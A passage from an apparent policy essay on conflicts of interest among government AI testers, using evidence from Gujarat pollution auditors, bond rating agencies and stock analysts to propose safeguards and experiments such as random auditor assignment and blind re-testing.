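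Clifford resigned on 6 September, writing that he did not want the Anthropic role to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, wrote that the safeguards had lasted five days. Officials had agreed them weeks earlier, so the five days cover only the time when people outside government could judge them. Onwurah was still not satisfied, and Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes her as saying that "questions remain".

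McDonald let Clifford stay as chair until 6 November and added stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to stay out of decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic.

That last condition deals with a problem that a testing body would also face. A tester who used to work at OpenAI can easily step aside from a report on an OpenAI model, but less easily from choosing the institute's methods. If OpenAI's models did badly on one kind of test, dropping that test for every company would help OpenAI most, even though the decision wouldn't name OpenAI.

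### The rules on conflicts

General civil service rules already cover some of these situations. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect a company if they own shares in it or are negotiating for a job with it. An ethics regulation also usually bars new officials from working for a year on specific matters involving a recent employer, unless their agency allows it. After leaving government, officials may never represent a company before it on a specific matter they handled personally, but they may usually work for that company.

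In Britain, the business appointment rules require many departing civil servants to seek approval for outside jobs. The government can attach conditions for up to two years, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

These rules work best once a conflict has become concrete. A CAISI employee who starts job talks with a developer has to step aside from matters affecting that developer, but one who hopes to be hired next year generally does not. The patent study suggests that the hope alone may be enough to influence their work. Extending the rules to cover such hopes would be impractical, because nobody can check them and nearly every young specialist would have them.

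Kempf prefers targeted limits to a ban on joining the industry, such as barring analysts only from companies they have recently rated. That makes sense where there are many possible employers. In AI testing, the two policies could have much the same effect, because a tester may have worked on models from every leading developer within a year or two. An institute could instead assign each tester to one or two developers and bar moves only to those. The institute would lose some flexibility and testers would compare fewer models, but they could still work elsewhere in the industry.

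### The case for hiring from industry

A testing institute without staff from industry may lack the skill to find faults. Former developers know which shortcuts engineers take under pressure, which settings bring out a model's full abilities and which explanations from a company sound wrong. An institute that lacks this knowledge has to ask the developer, so it depends on the company it is testing instead of on people hired from industry.

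A hypothetical example shows how much bias might be worth tolerating. Suppose a model has 20 serious flaws. A team with industry experience finds 15 but publishes only 12, out of loyalty or ambition. A team without that experience finds 6 and publishes them all. The public learns of twice as many flaws from the biased team, and the developer can fix more too. The experienced team would have to withhold more than 9 of its 15 findings, or 60%, before its reports became less informative than the other team's.

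The numbers are invented, and the comparison ignores that readers of the biased report don't know anything is missing, and that the three missing flaws may be the most embarrassing ones. But UK AISI's record suggests that its testers are skilled. CEPA credits it with finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A team of generalists would probably have found fewer.

Strict limits on leaving would also make it harder to hire good people. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank regulators left sooner, and that 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that restricting moves could make this problem worse. AI companies pay far more than governments, so a specialist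 who would have to stay out of the industry for several years might never join an institute. Governments could raise pay, but even UK AISI's budget would cover few salaries at the level leading AI researchers earn.

Government testing bodies might do better to hire widely from industry but give part of the work to people who want careers elsewhere. Former developers could run the tests, while an academic who intends to return to a university decides which findings go into the public report. Summerfield's post suggests that UK AISI can recruit such people, though universities also rely on AI companies for money and computing power.

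### Data that would test the effect

No published study has measured whether staff moves affect government evaluations of AI models. Researchers could do so with a method like the patent study's. They would need a confidential record of every serious finding, showing who made it, which company it concerned, how severe the tester first thought it was, and what the institute eventually published. They would then add each tester's past and later employers, and compare how the same tester treated a future employer with how they treated other companies.

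The record should also include test plans, so that researchers could see which tests were dropped and who dropped them. Without those plans, the study would have the same gap as the one on SEC lawyers. Institutes could help by assigning testers to companies at random where the testers' skills allow. A separate team could also grade a sample of findings without knowing which developer made the model, as Moody's had a different team correct its analysts' ratings.

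The main difficulty is the small number of cases. The patent study covered a million decisions, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Suppose testers normally publish 60% of serious findings but only 50% of those about a future employer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need almost 400 findings about future employers and as many about other companies. They would need more if a few testers had made most of the findings. If testers published only 30% of findings about future employers, about 40 findings in each group would be enough.

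An experiment could produce results sooner. Researchers could give testers records of a model's behaviour with the developer's name changed at random, and ask them to rate each flaw and draft a public summary. They would also ask testers confidentially where they had worked and where they hoped to work next. If testers rated a flaw as less serious when the records named a company they hoped to join, that would support the quid pro quo hypothesis. If they rated it the same but wrote a gentler summary, ambition would be affecting their public reporting but not their assessment of the flaw.

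## Experiments and rule changes that altered an assessor's dependence

Assessors who depend heavily on a company may differ from other assessors in many ways, so comparing the two groups' reports doesn't establish whether dependence caused any differences. Changing the dependence and seeing whether the reports change is more informative. Researchers did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In finance, a change in business practice and a new law provided rougher tests.

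### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a private audit firm. The firm's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict on paper, because a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

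Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. Both auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the board to change the system for some factories in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system with four parts:

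1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor instead of the factory. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

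The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some readings at these factories too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check reports under both systems.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

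| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra passes in auditors' reports compared with repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

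The reform removed about 80% of the false passes, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the reform attracting firms that were already more honest.

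About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the usual system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

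The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power more than 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports probably led to cleaner factories only because the board punished the worst offenders. UK AISI has no such regulator to act on its findings, so more candid reports might have less effect on developers.

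### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Taking away the factories' power to hire and pay auditors may not have been enough on its own, because the auditors in the reformed system also knew from the start that someone might repeat their readings.

Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at factories in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the usual system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect by itself, although something else might have changed for those factories at the same time. Repeat readings may also have helped, since audit firms whose readings had recently been repeated at a factory in the usual system then reported more accurately at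 other such factories.

Higher pay probably had little effect by itself. Firms that earned the larger fee still filed more lenient reports for the factories that hired them directly.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. A reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors were not randomly assigned. A government that paid for AI audits but let developers choose the auditors would therefore fix only part of the problem.

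### Bias in honest judgements

A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading without taking one knew it was false, but people can also favour a client while believing they are being fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%.

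None of these auditors had a real client to lose. They also had reason to be careful, since all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction. But the difference between the groups was modest. When the auditors made their own valuations, those working for the company again favoured it, though the gap was not statistically significant.

A second experiment tested whether people could put their role aside. The 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, were in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two each advised one of them. After giving their client advice, the advisers wrote estimates of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

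On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. The researchers paid some advisers a flat fee, some according to the sale price, and some partly through future business that the client could choose to give them. How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates.

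In a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, but the private estimates still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Having advisers spend a few minutes getting to know their clients made no significant difference.

These results suggest that a fixed salary does not guarantee an impartial judgement. They are weaker evidence that money has no effect, because the second experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions. Some advisers may also have wanted their private figure to match the advice they had just given. Unlike real auditors, none of them risked punishment for fraud.

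*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. For a testing institute, the risk is probably greatest when the same people help a developer and judge it. A tester who has spent three months helping to repair a model's safeguards may sincerely think the safeguards are better than they are. The effect might be smaller than in the experiments, because a tester does not have to argue the developer's case. An institute could reduce it further by having one team help with repairs and another write the public assessment.

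### When a rating agency began to charge borrowers

The credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For four years, only Moody's depended on fees from the companies it rated.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P changed its fees, and no different afterwards. If S&P had raised its ratings because companies were becoming safer, Moody's should have raised its ratings too.

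According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving about $51,000 a year in 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that S&P was responding to paying customers, since a general change in its methods should have affected the other bonds too.

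Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a more favourable explanation for why agencies gave higher ratings to companies that paid them. A company may tell an agency more once the two have a contract, so the higher ratings could reflect better information. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from agencies they paid later earned higher profits, and those agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid.

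Later evidence is also mixed. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors do seem to have some doubts about issuer-paid ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest when an issuer-paid rating was more favourable than an investor-paid one.

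Bonsall's objection matters for AI testing because close contact with a developer also brings information. If a tester gets deeper access to a model and then writes a more favourable report than before, it may have become more lenient, or it may have learned that the developer had fixed an old flaw. One way to tell would be to check later events, as Bonsall did with defaults. If users kept finding serious flaws in models that had received favourable reports, leniency would be more likely.

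Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. An experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that raters favour the interests of investors when investors pay them, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the effect.

### Analysts who needed managers to talk to them

The closest financial parallel to voluntary access is the information that company managers give stock analysts. Analysts forecast companies' profits and recommend whether to buy or sell their shares. The companies do not employ them, but managers can make their work much easier by returning calls and explaining the figures. Until 2000, American managers could often give important information to some analysts before the public had it.

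The SEC worried that managers were using selective disclosure to reward friendly analysts. Its *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) warned that analysts "may feel pressured to report favorably about a company" to keep their access, and cited reports that companies had shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. Some commenters on the proposal wanted companies to improve voluntarily. The SEC replied that voluntary steps had been "far from fully effective", since selective disclosure had continued even after the agency drew attention to it.

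The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect in October 2000. A company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to analysts or investors must publish it at the same time. If the company discloses such information by accident, it must publish it promptly. Managers may still tell analysts nothing, but they may no longer give important news only to the analysts they like.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers had favoured friendly analysts. They could not listen to private calls, so they used the accuracy of analysts' profit forecasts to infer how much managers had told each analyst. If managers rewarded praise, an analyst's forecasts should have improved relative to other analysts' after a favourable recommendation. University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations*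 (2006) reports a sample of roughly 20,000 recommendations made between September 1993 and June 2002.

Chen and Matsumoto found that, before the rule, analysts who made more favourable recommendations improved their accuracy more than those who made less favourable ones. They no longer found this difference after the rule. The result from before the rule supports the publication model's assumption that a critical assessor may lose access. It does not show that analysts softened their recommendations to keep access, although Matsumoto pointed out that they had good reason to.

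The later result is less certain because the data cover about seven years before the rule and only 20 months after it, so a smaller remaining bias would have been hard to detect. In its summary, the university says only that the rule may have been "marginally effective".

Some evidence suggests that analysts' own behaviour changed. Chen and Palmon, in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, found that analysts treated good and bad news more evenly in later years. But the change followed both the 2000 rule and a 2003 legal settlement with large investment banks over conflicts of interest in their research, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

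The rule limited what managers could say in private, but private meetings continued and access to managers also remained valuable. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2012) found that analysts whose firms hosted investor conferences with a company still produced more accurate forecasts and more influential recommendations about it than other analysts did.

In September 2005 the SEC lost its first court case under the rule, against the software company Siebel Systems, and the loss weakened the rule for a few years. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) found in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* that share prices then moved more in response to analysts' reports, particularly when the analysts mentioned a recent meeting with management. They found no clear change for foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States but which the rule did not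 cover. They infer that managers had started sharing more information in private again. The effect faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009.

This suggests that a ban on favouritism works only while companies expect the authorities to enforce it. It also makes Chen and Matsumoto's result more convincing, because private disclosure seems to have fallen when the rule was credible and risen when it was not.

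### How far the results carry over to AI testers

In Gujarat, a factory could replace its auditor but could not lawfully refuse an audit, so the researchers only had to pay the auditors in the factory's place. A central fund could pay AI testers, but it could not give them an unreleased model if the developer refused to provide it. Random assignment of testers would therefore mean little unless developers had to accept the tester assigned to them, by law or under a binding agreement.

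No developer controls government testers' salaries, so they already have something like the central pool that paid the Gujarat auditors. But they have no guaranteed access and, as far as the public knows, nobody routinely repeats a random share of their tests. If the repeat readings caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, regular repeat tests could improve the testers' reports even if access stayed voluntary.

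The number of clients also matters. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year, so it might lose a fifteenth of its work if a dissatisfied factory dropped it. An AI tester with five equally important developers could lose a fifth of its work if one withdrew. However, the Gujarat auditors had to compete for business from hundreds of factories, and a reputation for leniency helped them get it. A national institute has less need to attract customers this way.

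Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Two competent laboratories that test the same chimney within a few days of each other should get similar readings. A disagreement between competent AI testing teams would be much weaker evidence of dishonesty, because one team may have thought of a better jailbreak.

The analysts' situation resembles that of AI testers more closely, since company managers controlled information that analysts could not easily get elsewhere. The SEC's remedy was to require companies to publish material information they shared with analysts, but a developer cannot safely publish everything it shows a government tester. The SEC's rule also does not restrict what companies tell government agencies.

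A similar rule for AI could require equal treatment of testers without requiring publication. A developer that gave one qualified tester early access to a model would have to offer the same access to the others, and it could not exclude a tester for writing a critical report. Access would still be voluntary, so a developer might respond by giving it to nobody. Companies' critics and supporters argued in 2000 about whether the SEC's rule would similarly make managers stop talking to analysts.

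### Designs for testing AI evaluators

None of these studies involved AI, but researchers could adapt their methods. The Gujarat design would suit private auditors best. Developers can choose their own auditors for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and for those that six companies have promised the White House, much as the Gujarat factories chose theirs. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified audit firms, collect a fee from every developer and assign each developer an auditor at random.

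To measure the effect, the regulator could use the lottery for half the audits and let developers choose the auditor for the other half. Ideally, each audit firm would do some of both, so researchers could compare the same firm's reports under the two systems. An appointment might need to last two or three years, because an auditor takes time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work of this kind. Because there are only a few large developers, collecting enough audits for a clear result could take several years.

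Blind re-testing would be easier to start, and a government institute could do it without a new law if developers agreed. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests without seeing the first team's results. Both teams would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and computing budget. Otherwise, their results could differ because of unequal access, and readers could wrongly conclude that one team had been less honest.

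Suppose the first team understated five serious results. If the second team repeated a fifth of all tests, it would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of those five. With ten understated results, the chance would be about 89%. The second team might still miss a flaw even if it repeated the right test. The institutes could learn how often this happens by planting known flaws in a practice model and counting how many each team reported.

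The second team should also be free to add a few tests of its own, in case the first team left an awkward one out of the plan. Ideally, its members would have no dealings with the developer and would not need access to its next model. A team from another government might be more independent, though the White House hold of September 2026 showed that foreign access can also be fragile.

The most direct experiment would vary only the risk of losing access. Researchers could plant several flaws in an openly available model and ask professional testers to examine it for a fictional developer. The researchers would promise half the testers access to the developer's next model whatever they wrote, and tell the other half that the developer would decide on access after reading their reports. All testers would receive the same pay, time and tools.

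Each tester would rate the flaws confidentially and then write a report for publication. If 60% of the testers with guaranteed access published the most serious flaw, compared with 40% of the others, the researchers would need almost 100 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so most participants would have to come from private firms and universities.
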